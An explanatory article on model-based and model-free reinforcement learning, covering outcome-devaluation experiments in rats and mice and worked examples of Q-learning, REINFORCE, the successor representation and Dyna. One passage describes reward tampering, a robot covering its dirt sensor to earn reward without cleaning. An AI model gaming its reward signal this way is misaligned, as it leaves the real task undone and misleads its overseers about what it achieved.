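# Model-based and model-free control, and which of them keeps goals tied to outcomes

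## What it means for behaviour to be tied to its outcome

Model-based and model-free control are two ways of using past experience to choose actions. A model-based learner predicts the result of each available action and picks the one whose result it judges best. A model-free learner tends to repeat actions that were rewarded before, without predicting their results. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the distinction to explain how animals and people act, and computer scientists use it to classify algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards.

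An experiment with rats can show whether behaviour is tied to its outcome. A rat first learns to press a lever that delivers a food pellet. Later, away from the lever, an experimenter lets it eat the same pellets and then makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike them. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, so it can't learn anything new from them. If the rat presses because it expects those pellets, its pressing should drop immediately. If it presses only because pressing was rewarded in the past, the illness should make no difference, and the rat should keep working for food it would refuse to eat. Rats have done both. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) identifies long training on certain reward schedules as one cause of persistent pressing.

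### The parts of a decision problem

Reinforcement learning describes the rat's behaviour using a few terms. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a lever within reach and an empty tray. An *action* is something the learner can do in that state. An *outcome* is the state of the world that an action brings about, here a pellet in the tray. The *reward signal* is the number that a learning process uses to change behaviour, and brains have teaching signals that work similarly. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a reward to each state or outcome. In an animal, this rule changes with its needs, so water is worth more when the animal is thirsty.

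The pellet is a visible object in a tray, while the reward signal is an event inside the learner or, for a computer program, inside the training process. The two are easy to confuse because the signal ordinarily follows the pellet.

The rat's problem looks like this:

```
From the state "lever in reach, tray empty":

  press  -- 9 times in 10 -->  pellet in tray    reward 1
  press  -- 1 time in 10  -->  tray still empty  reward 0
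  groom  -- every time    -->  tray still empty  reward 0
```

Researchers call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, and the learner needs one that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. The *value* of an action is the total reward the learner can expect after taking it, with later rewards usually counting for less.

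A model-based learner has a *world model*, learned knowledge of which states follow from which actions, and it computes values from the model when it needs them:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. P is the world model's probability of reaching the next state s′, R is the reward function, V is the value of the best course of action from s′ onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Σ sums over all possible next states. If the rat's problem ends as soon as the pellet does or does not arrive, the sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for pressing and 0 for grooming. Longer problems require searching a branching tree of possible futures, and the work grows fast with each further step. With only three actions in each state, a ten-step plan requires comparing 59,049 sequences.

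A model-free learner skips the search. It keeps a *cached value*, a stored estimate of the total reward that follows an action, and adjusts it after each try:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. The bracketed term is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The stored value of the next state serves as an estimate of the rewards still to come. Suppose the cached value of pressing is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and a pellet arrives. The error is 0.5, so the cached value rises to 0.55. After enough presses it hovers around 0.9. Dolan and Dayan cite considerable evidence that brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons signal this kind of error.

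Model-free control can work without cached values. A *policy gradient* method directly raises the probability of actions followed by more reward than expected, so training produces a set of tendencies to act.

The planner and the caching learner have now arrived at the same figure, 0.9, and press the same lever. An observer could not tell them apart under the training conditions, a difficulty that Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, find in most laboratory tasks where reward guides choice. The learners differ in what they store. The caching learner's model-free update discards information about the specific outcome, so a food pellet and a sip of sugar water that produce the same reward have the same effect on what it stores.

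*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, illustrates the trade-off between model-free and model-based control with the journey home from work. Someone who has taken one route many times can follow it quickly and with little thought. If their partner asks them to buy toilet paper, they have to remember the errand and plan a route that passes the shop instead. When a road is blocked, a model-based learner updates one part of its world model and every plan it computes from the model reflects the change, whereas a model-free learner has to relearn its cached values through experience.

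Kool and colleagues count the reward function as part of the world model. Separating them is useful because the value of an outcome and the way the world works can each change without the other.

### From the law of effect to cognitive maps

The American psychologist Thorndike (1911) stated the model-free idea in *Animal Intelligence* as the law of effect. Of several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike thought that this law and a companion law about repetition could account for all learning, and he rejected the view that the idea of an act's result can by itself produce the act. On this account, a cat that escapes from a box by turning a button need not have escape in mind, because the box itself has come to trigger the response.

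Thorndike recognised that the law had a weakness with delayed rewards. A cat would learn quickly if the door opened one second after the cat turned the button, but would almost certainly never learn if the delay was five hundred seconds. Modern model-free algorithms handle this by passing value backwards. Once a late step in a sequence has a high cached value, reaching it acts as a reward for the step before. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, still treat Thorndike's principle as central to these algorithms. They call model-free evaluation retrospective, because it chains prediction errors backwards over past actions, and model-based evaluation prospective, because it assesses the available futures directly.

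Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes at Berkeley, thought the stimulus-response account of behaviour was much too simple. Its defenders compared the nervous system to a telephone switchboard that connected incoming sensations to outgoing movements. Tolman argued that a rat forms something like a map of its surroundings and uses it to find its way. The classic evidence is latent learning. Tolman and Honzik ran rats through a maze without food for ten days, and the rats kept entering blind alleys. From the eleventh day they put food at the end, and the errors fell abruptly. The rats had evidently learned much of the layout without any food to reinforce it.

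Other researchers got a similar effect in an experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for water and some for a sodium solution. The experimenters later deprived them of salt and let them press the lever with neither liquid available. The rats that had earned sodium pressed more than those that had earned water. Salt had been irrelevant to them during training, yet they had learned something about the saltiness of what the lever produced. Unlike the outcome in the sick rat's case, this one gained value after training.

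There were also hints that rats searched the map before choosing. They often hesitated at junctions and looked back and forth, though less as they learned the task. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that normally fire when a rat is at a particular spot. Much later, recordings showed that at such junctions their activity swept ahead of the rat's position.

Still, mazes are awkward evidence because experimenters have trouble controlling what a moving animal senses. Dolan and Dayan add that navigation may rely on special-purpose machinery for geometry, in which case it would reveal little about action in general. Researchers therefore had to study simpler actions to find a sharper criterion.

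### The belief and desire criteria

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defended a criterion they had proposed in 1990. They argued that an animal's action should be explained by what the animal thinks and wants only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief that it causes the outcome and a desire for that outcome.

The usual test of desire is *outcome devaluation*, the procedure in the opening example. The experimenter makes the outcome less wanted and checks whether the action declines without further feedback. In *contingency degradation*, the usual test of belief, the experimenter makes food arrive just as often whether or not the rat presses, and checks whether pressing declines. A planner with an accurate world model should pass both tests, since devaluation changes the R in its calculation and degradation changes the P.

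Timing matters in both tests, because almost any learner will stop pressing a lever after enough presses with poor results. *Outcome sensitivity* means changing the action when its outcome loses value, or no longer depends on it, before any retraining on that action. Contingency degradation tests this less cleanly, because the animal usually has to experience the new contingency to learn about it, which gives a model-free learner time to adjust as well.

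Neither criterion is enough alone. After the illness, a rat might press less because it has lost its appetite in general, without knowing that this lever produces those pellets. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, therefore require that the effect of devaluation depend on the relation between the action and its outcome. Experimenters can check this with two levers that earn different flavours of pellet, only one of which is paired with illness. A general loss of appetite would reduce pressing on both levers, whereas a rat that knows which lever earns which flavour should avoid only the lever that earned the flavour paired with illness.

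Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon whose pecking was not guided by a belief about its outcome. A small visual stimulus had always signalled food, and the bird pecked at it. The experimenter then cancelled the food on every trial in which the bird pecked, so the stimulus stopped signalling food and the pecking died away. Once the bird stopped pecking, the food came back, the stimulus signalled food again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through two full cycles in forty trials. Food drove the pecking, but the bird did not act on the fact that pecking prevented the food.

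A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Sugar solution should be worth more than dry pellets to a thirsty rat, so switching a rat from hunger to thirst should change how it works for each. Dickinson and Dawson found that it did so only if the rats had previously consumed both foods while thirsty. If the rats lacked that experience, an experimenter could easily conclude that their actions were not goal-directed, when they had never learned what the foods were worth to them when thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson concede that a null result can always mean that the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

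Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it passes both tests, and a *habit* if its usual cue triggers it and it fails the tests. Many researchers, including Dolan and Dayan, map goal-directed action onto model-based control and habit onto model-free control. The mapping is natural but disputed. The psychological terms describe how behaviour responds to a test, while the computational terms describe processes inside the learner.

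### Three things that "goal" can mean

In everyday speech the rat's goal is the pellet. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, a review of the neuroscience, uses the word this way, for specific states of the external world that the agent represents and wants. But people also say that a learner "has the goal" of pressing when they mean only that pressing has a high cached value. And they say that a reinforcement learner's goal is reward, which suggests that the learner seeks the reward signal. These claims predict different behaviour. In the table, the rat has its lever and an imaginary wire that can deliver the reward signal without a pellet. The first and last rows assume a learner that plans.

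| What drives the pressing | The pellets become sickening | The wire becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome: food in the tray | Pressing stops | The learner ignores the wire |
| The cached value of pressing | Pressing continues until new experience lowers the value | No change at first; then the learner repeats whatever the signal happened to follow |
| The reward signal | Pressing stops, because the pellets no longer bring the signal | The learner goes for the wire |

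A planner whose goal is food and a planner whose goal is the signal behave identically when the pellets go bad. So although outcome devaluation can reveal a learner that relies on cached values, it cannot distinguish these two planners. That requires a situation in which the signal occurs without the outcome, or the outcome without the signal.

Training a learner by reward does not determine whether its behaviour is tied to its outcome. In Thorndike's account, satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, and the animal needs no idea of satisfaction for this to happen. Thorndike also saw that satisfaction may be a poor guide to what is good for the animal. People find overeating and drunkenness very satisfying, and some conditions that are useful to a species annoy its members.

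Engineers train an artificial agent with a number that stands in for the outcome they want, because training cannot use the outcome itself. Suppose they want a robot to keep a floor clean, and the reward function computes the number from a dirt sensor's reading. They hope training will produce a robot whose goal is a clean floor. It might instead produce a robot that keeps repeating its sweeping movements when they no longer clean anything, or one that plans ahead to get a good reading and covers the sensor, a form of what researchers call reward tampering. All three robots do the same job as long as sweeping cleans the floor and the sensor works.

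A world model would seem to help with the first failure, since a robot that predicts the results of its sweeping can notice that the floor will stay dirty. Experiments have to establish whether artificial agents that plan stay sensitive to outcomes in this way while agents trained by value caching or policy gradients do not. A planner also still needs a goal, and it remains an open question whether that goal could turn out to be the reward signal.

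## How each kind of learner responds when an outcome loses its value

Learners that behave identically in training can behave differently after a single change, and a simple example shows why. A learner starts each trial at a junction. Going left takes it to a room with food, worth 10 to it, and going right takes it to a room with water, worth 6. The trial ends when it reaches either room.

```
            left   -->  food room    reward 10
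junction
            right  -->  water room   reward 6
```

After many trials, the experimenter makes the food worth 0, as though it had become sickening. The experimenter repeatedly carries the learner to the food room, bypassing the junction, until it has fully learned the food's new value. The experimenter then tests which way the learner goes at the junction. Right is now the better choice, but the learner has never gone left and found worthless food there.

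### What each learner stores

Q-learning, a standard way to learn cached values, uses the prediction-error rule with V(s′) set to the highest cached value among the actions available in the next state. It is a temporal-difference method, meaning that it learns from the next state's estimated value. Here the trial ends in the room, so V(s′) is 0, and γ is 1 for simplicity. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the cached value of left rises to 1 after the first visit to the food, 1.9 after the second, and 9.95 after fifty. Suppose training continues until left reaches 10 and right reaches 6.

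A planner learns where each action leads and what each place is worth. For small problems it can learn the transitions by counting, with a formula that Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give in their survey of the field:

P(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

The top line is the number of times that action a in state s has led to s′, and the bottom line is the number of times the learner has taken that action there. For the worth of each place, it can use a prediction error with no term for the future:

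R(s′) ← R(s′) + α × [r − R(s′)]

At the junction, the planner multiplies the probability of reaching each room by that room's value, which gives 1 × 10 for left and 1 × 6 for right.

A policy-gradient learner chooses without either kind of estimate. It has a numerical preference for each action, and only the gap between the preferences matters:

p(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 0 gives even odds, and a gap of 3 gives a 95% chance of going left. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of rules called REINFORCE for adjusting numbers like these. With two actions, the rule after each trial is:

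```
chosen action's preference:   add       α × (r − b) × (1 − p)
other action's preference:    subtract  α × (r − b) × (1 − p)
```

Here p is the probability the learner gave to the action it chose, and b is the *baseline*, often a running average of recent rewards. A reward above the baseline makes the chosen action more likely, and one below it makes the action less likely. The factor 1 − p is the slope of the logarithm of the action's probability, and it keeps adjustments small when the learner is nearly certain to take the action. Suppose training produces a gap of 3, and a baseline of 10 because almost every recent trial has ended with food.

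### The first choice after devaluation

The visits to the food room have lowered the planner's R for that room to 0. Back at the junction, it computes 0 for left and 6 for right, so it goes right on the first trial. It can do this because it stores the food's value with the food room. If it had stored the reward with the action, as "left earns 10", the visits would not have changed anything it uses at the junction.

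The Q-learner took no action at the junction during those visits, so its rule did not change the cached value of left, which is still 10. It goes left and receives nothing. The prediction error is −10, and the cached value falls to 9. Four more visits lower it to 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and 5.9 (10 × 0.9⁵), so left drops below 6 only after five wasted visits. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay, but even a rate of 1 would require one wasted visit. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated a range of learners in grid mazes and found the same kind of all-or-nothing difference, in that when a learner failed one of their tests, no setting of its parameters could make it pass.

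The policy-gradient learner changes even more slowly with these numbers. On the first wasted visit, the reward is 10 below the baseline, and the learner had about a 95.3% chance of going left. The rule subtracts 0.1 × 10 × 0.047, or 0.047, from the preference for left and adds the same amount to the preference for right. The gap between the preferences shrinks from 3 to about 2.91, and the chance of going left falls to 94.8%. The steps grow as that chance falls, but if the learner went left every time and the baseline stayed at 10, it would still need thirteen wasted visits before it favoured the water.

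With no baseline, a wasted visit has no effect, because the reward is 0 and the adjustment is therefore 0.1 × 0 × 0.047 = 0. The gap would still be 3 after a thousand such visits. Williams notes that when rewards can only be 0 or 1, a simple version of the rule with a zero baseline is the same as an older rule called linear reward-inaction, in which only a reward changes the learner.

This learner can still recover, because it goes right about once in 21 trials. It then receives 6, and the gap shrinks by 1.14. If the baseline were still at 10, the same reward would fall below it and widen the gap by 0.76. Averaged over the two possible choices, however, the gap shrinks by 0.054 on the next trial with or without a baseline. Williams proved more generally that the average adjustment follows the slope of expected reward for any baseline that does not depend on the action just taken. A baseline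 therefore affects which trials change the preferences, but it can't make the learner respond to what happened in the food room.

### When the corridors swap

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth. The experimenter can also change where an action leads, by restoring the food's value to 10 and swapping the far ends of the corridors, so that left leads to water and right leads to food. To show the learner this change without using the junction, the experimenter has to place it somewhere between the junction and the rooms. Each corridor therefore becomes its own state, and the learner now moves from the junction to a corridor and then to a room.

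The extra state already slows the Q-learner's response to devaluation. On its first return to the junction after the food has gone bad, it steps into the left corridor, whose cached value is still 10, so there is no prediction error and the value of going left at the junction doesn't change. When it then reaches the room, only the corridor's value falls. The drop in value spreads back one state at a time, so the learner now makes fourteen wasted visits instead of five.

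The longer path also distinguishes a planner from a learner that caches a value for each place and looks one step ahead before moving. In the short version of the example, this learner would see that the food room's value had dropped to 0 and go right, as a planner would. With corridors, it finds a cached value of 10 one step ahead and goes left. Russek and colleagues tested a learner of this kind on a version of Tolman's latent-learning maze. It learned that one location held a reward, but nothing about the paths leading there.

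Now the corridors swap. The experimenter puts the learner in the left corridor, lets it walk to the water, and then does the same with the right corridor and the food. How fast a planner adapts depends on how it learns transitions. If it counts, and it walked each corridor 100 times in training, it needs more than 100 new walks along each before it expects the new room more than the old one. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, use a fixed learning rate for transitions as well as rewards:

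P(s′ | s, a) ← P(s′ | s, a) + α × [1 if s′ followed, otherwise 0, − P(s′ | s, a)]

With a rate of 0.1, seven walks along each corridor are enough to make the planner's estimated value for right higher than for left, so it goes right on its first trial at the junction.

The Q-learner goes left, and this time it may never stop. Each visit now earns 6, so the cached value of left falls from 10 towards 6 but never below it. The cached value of right is still 6 because right used to lead to water. A learner that always takes the action with the higher value would keep collecting water and never learn that right leads to food. It would find the food only if something else, such as a rule for random exploration, made it occasionally try right.

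Policy-gradient learners also keep going left at first. A reward of 6 is below the baseline of 10, so it slightly weakens the preference for left. Without a baseline, the same reward strengthens that preference.

### The successor representation

Some designs are cheaper than full planning and still adapt to certain changes. The *successor representation*, which Dayan proposed in the 1990s, is one of them. For each state, it stores how often the learner can expect to visit every other state from there on, with later visits counting for less. Russek and colleagues write the expected visits as M(s, s′), and the value of a state is then a simple sum:

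V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

The learner can acquire M by a temporal-difference rule. It has the same form as the rule for cached values, except that it predicts visits instead of reward:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α × [1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

The dot stands for a whole row of predictions, and 1ₛ is a row of zeros with a 1 at the current state. An equivalent version stores a row for each action. After training, the rows for the two choices at the junction contain these predictions about the rooms:

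| Choice at the junction | Expected visits to the food room | Expected visits to the water room |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |

Before devaluation, the value of left is 1 × 10 + 0 × 6 = 10. Once the learner has found that the food is worth 0, the same sum gives 0, and the learner goes right at once. It doesn't need to search through possible futures, because M already contains the result of that search. *Reward Bases* points out that a learner that stores M can easily recompute every value after any change in reward. However, M can take a lot of memory, since a world of 1,000 states requires a table with a million entries.

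This learner chooses the wrong direction after the swap. Walking along the corridors updates the rows for the corridors, but the row for going left at the junction still predicts the food room. Multiplying that prediction by the food's worth gives 10, so the learner goes left and arrives at the water. It has to set off from the junction again to correct that row. In the simulations by Russek and colleagues, a learner of this kind passed the latent-learning test but failed a detour test, in which it met a new barrier and then had to choose a route from the start.

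Russek and colleagues also tried computing M at the moment of choice from one-step transitions. This fixes the detour problem, but the predicted visits still depend on what the learner usually does along the way. For example, the right corridor might have a side door that the learner tried early in training, found led to an empty room, and has walked past ever since. The experimenter restores the original corridors, puts a treat worth 20 behind the door and carries the learner into the room to find it. A full planner works out that it should go right and use the door. A learner using the successor representation still predicts that going right will end at the water, because its predictions assume it will walk past the door as usual, so it goes left for the food. Russek and colleagues call this kind of test *policy revaluation*, since the new reward requires a different choice further along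 the path.

### Dyna and offline retraining

Dyna, a design by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, keeps the cached values and uses a world model to retrain them. Between real actions, the learner draws a transition from its model, such as "left, then the food room, reward 0", and applies the Q-learning rule as if that had just happened. In the short version of the example, five simulated trips to the left lower the cached value from 10 to 5.9, as five real unrewarded trips would. This happens before the learner returns to the junction, so its first real choice is correct.

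Offline retraining also handles the swap. After the learner has walked the corridors, seven simulated trips in each direction raise the value of going right above the value of going left. Because the simulation includes trips to the right, the learner doesn't get stuck drinking water the way the Q-learner did.

Whether Dyna adjusts to a devalued outcome depends on how much time it has to replay and on what it replays. Russek and colleagues found that it passed all their tests with enough simulated steps and failed them all with too few. They also built a version that uses replay to retrain a successor representation, and it could still handle devaluation when replay was scarce. Replaying an old memory of going left and earning 10 would only confirm the old value, so the simulated trip has to include what the food is worth now. Experiments such as those in *Offline replay supports planning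 in human reinforcement learning* test whether people's brains do something similar between choices.

Dyna does not fit neatly on either side of the usual divide. At the junction it compares cached values, as a model-free learner does, but a world model has been correcting those values in the background. Moerland and colleagues count it as model-based reinforcement learning because it uses a model and also stores a general solution. By their definition, a pure planner that works out each choice afresh and stores no solution is doing planning, but not model-based reinforcement learning. For the question of outcomes, it is more useful to ask whether a learner adapts at its first real choice after each change:

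| Learner | Food loses its value | Corridors swap | Treat behind the side door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |
| Q-learning | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| REINFORCE, with or without a baseline | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation, learned from experience | Adapts | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation, computed from one-step transitions | Adapts | Adapts | Fails |
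| Dyna with enough replay | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts |
| Dyna with too little replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Whether policy-gradient learners do without value

Some researchers doubt that brains compute the value of actions at all, partly because the evidence from neural recordings has turned out weaker than it once looked. Several have recommended policy-gradient models for this reason, as a way to explain behaviour without value. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that such models need value for learning, even though they don't need it for acting. Their argument rests on the policy gradient theorem, which says how to change the parameters of a policy to increase J, the total reward it can expect:

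∇J = E[Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

The policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Q(s, a), the value of the action, sets how far to move in that direction, and E is an average over the situations the policy gets into. REINFORCE has no table of values, so it estimates Q(s, a) from a single trial using the *return*, the total reward from the action to the end of the trial.

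In the short version of the food-and-water example, one choice leads directly to one reward, so the return is just that reward and the role of value is hard to see. In the version with corridors, stepping into either corridor earns nothing, so a learner has to add up the rewards that follow to come to prefer left at the junction. Researchers call problems like the short version bandits and use them constantly in behavioural experiments. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that this has encouraged the mistaken belief that immediate reward drives policy-gradient learning in general.

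Fox and Loewenstein call the resulting estimate "volatile". The learner uses it for an update and then discards it, so it can't consult the estimate at the next choice. Q-learning, by contrast, stores values and derives its policy from them whenever it acts. Policy-gradient models may be simpler in having fewer parameters for a scientist to fit, but REINFORCE has to store a whole trial before it can learn, whereas Q-learning can update after every step.

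Whether the return, the sum of one trial's rewards, counts as a value makes little difference for devaluation, because the learner can compute it only after acting. When the food goes bad, the learner has no lower estimate for going left until it has gone left again, which is too late to guide the choice. A defender of value-free models could still object that adding up one trial's rewards hardly amounts to representing value. Fox and Loewenstein acknowledge that some policy-gradient methods don't even compute that sum directly, but they add that a mathematical transformation would recover value from what those methods store.

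A better value estimate doesn't automatically change behavior. Many systems pair a policy, called the actor, with a separate value estimate, called the critic. If the critic used a successor representation, its estimates would reflect the devaluation immediately, but the actor's preferences would stay the same until the next update.

### The condition for outcome sensitivity

A learner can have a world model and still be insensitive to outcomes. Wan and colleagues compared three simple learners, each with a model of transitions and rewards, in a grid with two exits. One exit gave a reward of 4 and the other gave 2, and all three learners did about equally well in training. The reward at the better exit then dropped to 1, but the learners could experience the drop only in a small zone around that exit.

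One learner changed its route across the whole grid. It used its model to update the values of states picked at random from anywhere on it, including states it had not visited since the change. The second was identical except that it updated only the state it occupied, so its values stayed out of date everywhere outside the zone. The third updated states everywhere, but its model predicted two steps ahead, and those predictions still reflected its old choices, much as the successor representation reflected the habit of walking past the side door. The second and third learners mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A model-free learner did better, because it kept heading for the devalued exit and collected 1. Wan and colleagues found similar weaknesses in well-known deep-learning planners.

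To be sensitive to outcomes, a learner must therefore, after the change and before the choice, recompute the evaluation that controls its choice. It must base this evaluation on the outcomes it predicts for each action and what those outcomes are worth now. If the change affects where actions lead, those predictions must also be current.

Dyna can recompute values during a rest rather than at the junction, as long as it finishes in time and updates the values that the learner will use. A learner can also meet the condition without searching through every possible future. The successor representation does so after devaluation because its stored predictions are still correct, but it fails after the swap because those predictions are then wrong.

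A full planner can also fail if it has the wrong value for an outcome. This may have happened to Dickinson and Dawson's rats that had never consumed the foods while thirsty.

Different mechanisms can make an animal stop working for an outcome that has lost its value, so a devaluation test cannot distinguish between them. A rat that stops pressing a lever for pellets it now finds sickening might be planning ahead, using stored predictions of where its actions lead, or using cached values that replay has already corrected.

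## Devaluation experiments in animals and people

Adams and Dickinson, working in Cambridge, reported the first success of the test with the lever and the sickening pellets in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food free. They then injected some rats with lithium chloride after they ate the earned food, and others after they ate the free food. The injections made the rats ill, and were repeated until the rats ate less of that food. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got food for it, those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so a general effect of illness could not explain the difference.

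Researchers now use several methods to make an outcome less desirable. Illness works slowly, but its effect lasts. A large free meal of one food just before the test reduces an animal's appetite for that food for about an hour and mostly spares its appetite for other foods. Experimenters can simply tell people that an outcome now costs money.

The test takes place in *extinction*, meaning that the action no longer produces the outcome. The experimenter wants to find out whether the rat anticipates bad results, and if pellets still arrived, the test would instead measure how fast it learns from them.

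All rats slow down in extinction because pressing earns nothing. Experimenters therefore keep the test short, often ten or fifteen minutes, and compare animals whose food has lost its value with animals whose food has not. They usually also offer the food to check that the first group refuses it. Without that check, they can't tell whether a rat that keeps pressing has a habit or still likes the pellets. This ambiguity has caused considerable trouble in experiments on people.

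### How training turns actions into habits

Adams (1982) varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as often as rats whose food was still good. Psychologists call such extended practice *overtraining*, and this result is the main reason they think repetition produces habits.

Devaluation also tends to reduce pressing more after training on a ratio schedule than after training on an interval schedule, as Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams reported in 1983. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, such as 1 in 20. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after an unpredictable wait, say 60 seconds on average, and the next press collects it. If a rat that presses every four seconds doubles its speed, the average time between pellets drops from 80 seconds to 40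 on the ratio schedule. On the interval schedule, it drops only from about 62 seconds to 61, because the rat spends nearly all of that time waiting for food to become available.

Dickinson has proposed that both effects occur because habits take over when an animal stops experiencing a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. A rat on an interval schedule experiences little connection between how fast it presses and how much it eats. The same is true of a well-practised rat that presses at a steady rate, because its pressing hardly varies. On this account, repetition matters mainly because it makes behaviour uniform. This could explain why Colwill and Rescorla (1985) found no effect of extended training in rats that worked at several responses for several rewards. Switching between the responses may have kept reminding the rats which response produced which reward.

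Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats on a 60-second interval schedule for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the rats with 8 days of training were sensitive to devaluation. Overtraining, the usual explanation, could account for the insensitivity after 16 days but not after 2. Rats may not yet have learned what the lever produces by then.

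### Damaging one kind of control and sparing the other

If actions and habits depend on different processes, brain damage should be able to remove one without the other. Two psychologists at Cardiff University tested this with 32 rats. They damaged the prelimbic cortex in 11 rats and the neighbouring infralimbic cortex in another 11, and gave the other 10 sham surgery. Both areas lie in the middle of the frontal part of the brain. After examining the brains, they kept the results from 10 rats with prelimbic damage, 7 with infralimbic damage and all 10 with sham surgery.

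Each rat learned to press a lever in two boxes. It earned about 500 rewards over 20 sessions in one box and at most 50 over 5 sessions in the other. One lever produced food pellets and the other produced sugar solution, so each rat could serve as its own comparison. Before a test, the rat had free access to one of the rewards for an hour. It was then tested for 15 minutes with each lever in extinction, meaning that presses earned no reward.

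| Surgery | After about 50 rewards | After about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | Sensitive to devaluation | Insensitive |
| Infralimbic damage | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| Prelimbic damage | Insensitive | Insensitive |

All three groups had learned to press equally quickly. Dolan and Dayan regard the result as strong evidence that goal-directed action needs the prelimbic area, while the infralimbic area lets habits take over. They also expect the two kinds of control to interact continuously in an undamaged brain. They note that researchers have not agreed which part of a human or monkey brain corresponds to the infralimbic cortex.

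The table simplifies the results for the infralimbic rats. According to *Investigating habits*, a 2014 review, the damage made these rats press more for the reward they still wanted, but did not make them press less for the one they had just eaten. The Cardiff researchers' explanation was that a full stomach reduces all habitual pressing, so the sham rats pressed less on both levers, whereas a rat that anticipates the outcome should press less only for the food it has had enough of.

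Another dissociation involves the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged the outer upper part of the striatum in some rats, then trained these and undamaged rats to press for sucrose on interval schedules, which usually produce habits. They then paired the sucrose with illness. Both groups reduced their drinking of it equally, but only the rats with the damage pressed less when tested without sucrose. In a second experiment, damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum did not have this effect. Yin and colleagues concluded that when the habit system fails, control of the action returns to the system that anticipates outcomes.

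A permanent lesion made before training can't show whether an ordinary animal with a habit has lost the knowledge of what its action does, or still has that knowledge but doesn't use it. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, used light to silence infralimbic neurons in mice at the moment of each press. Mice with an established habit became sensitive again to whether pressing produced the reward. They had evidently kept the ability to connect the action with its result.

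Mice can also form habits with their heads held still. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After some preliminary training, the mice spent either two or seven days on a 30-second interval schedule. The experimenters then gave them free access to one flavour for 45 minutes and recorded their lever pressing for ten minutes without reward. Mice that had spent two days on the schedule pressed much less if they had just drunk the flavour they had earned by pressing. Mice that had spent seven days on it pressed as much after either flavour.

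Manusky and colleagues also gave the mice an omission test, a severe form of contingency degradation. A drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the wait, so pressing only delayed the drink. Over an hour, the mice with longer training pressed more and received fewer drinks. They still pressed more the next day, in a test without drinks. When the researchers used a drug-controlled receptor to inhibit the dorsolateral striatum, which corresponds to the area that Yin and colleagues damaged, sensitivity to both tests returned. Holding a mouse's head still lets a microscope follow the same neurons for days, so researchers can now watch an individual brain as a habit forms.

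### When a rat has to taste the food again

Dickinson and Dawson's rats had to try a food while thirsty before thirst could change how they worked for it. Balleine and Dickinson found a similar requirement after illness. They trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sucrose in one session and made them ill once, immediately afterwards. The illness affected later pressing in extinction only if the rats had tasted the sucrose again before the test.

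Balleine and Dickinson explained this by dividing devaluation into two steps. The illness first creates a hidden connection between sucrose and nausea. When the rat next drinks sucrose, this connection makes the sucrose taste disgusting, and the rat learns from the taste that sucrose is now worth little. They called this second step *incentive learning*. If the rat had simply learned that sucrose predicts illness, one pairing should have been enough.

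Hunger works in a similar way. Rats that learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while full did not press harder when experimenters later made them hungry. They did so only after eating that food while hungry. In planning terms, these rats had an accurate world model but an out-of-date reward function.

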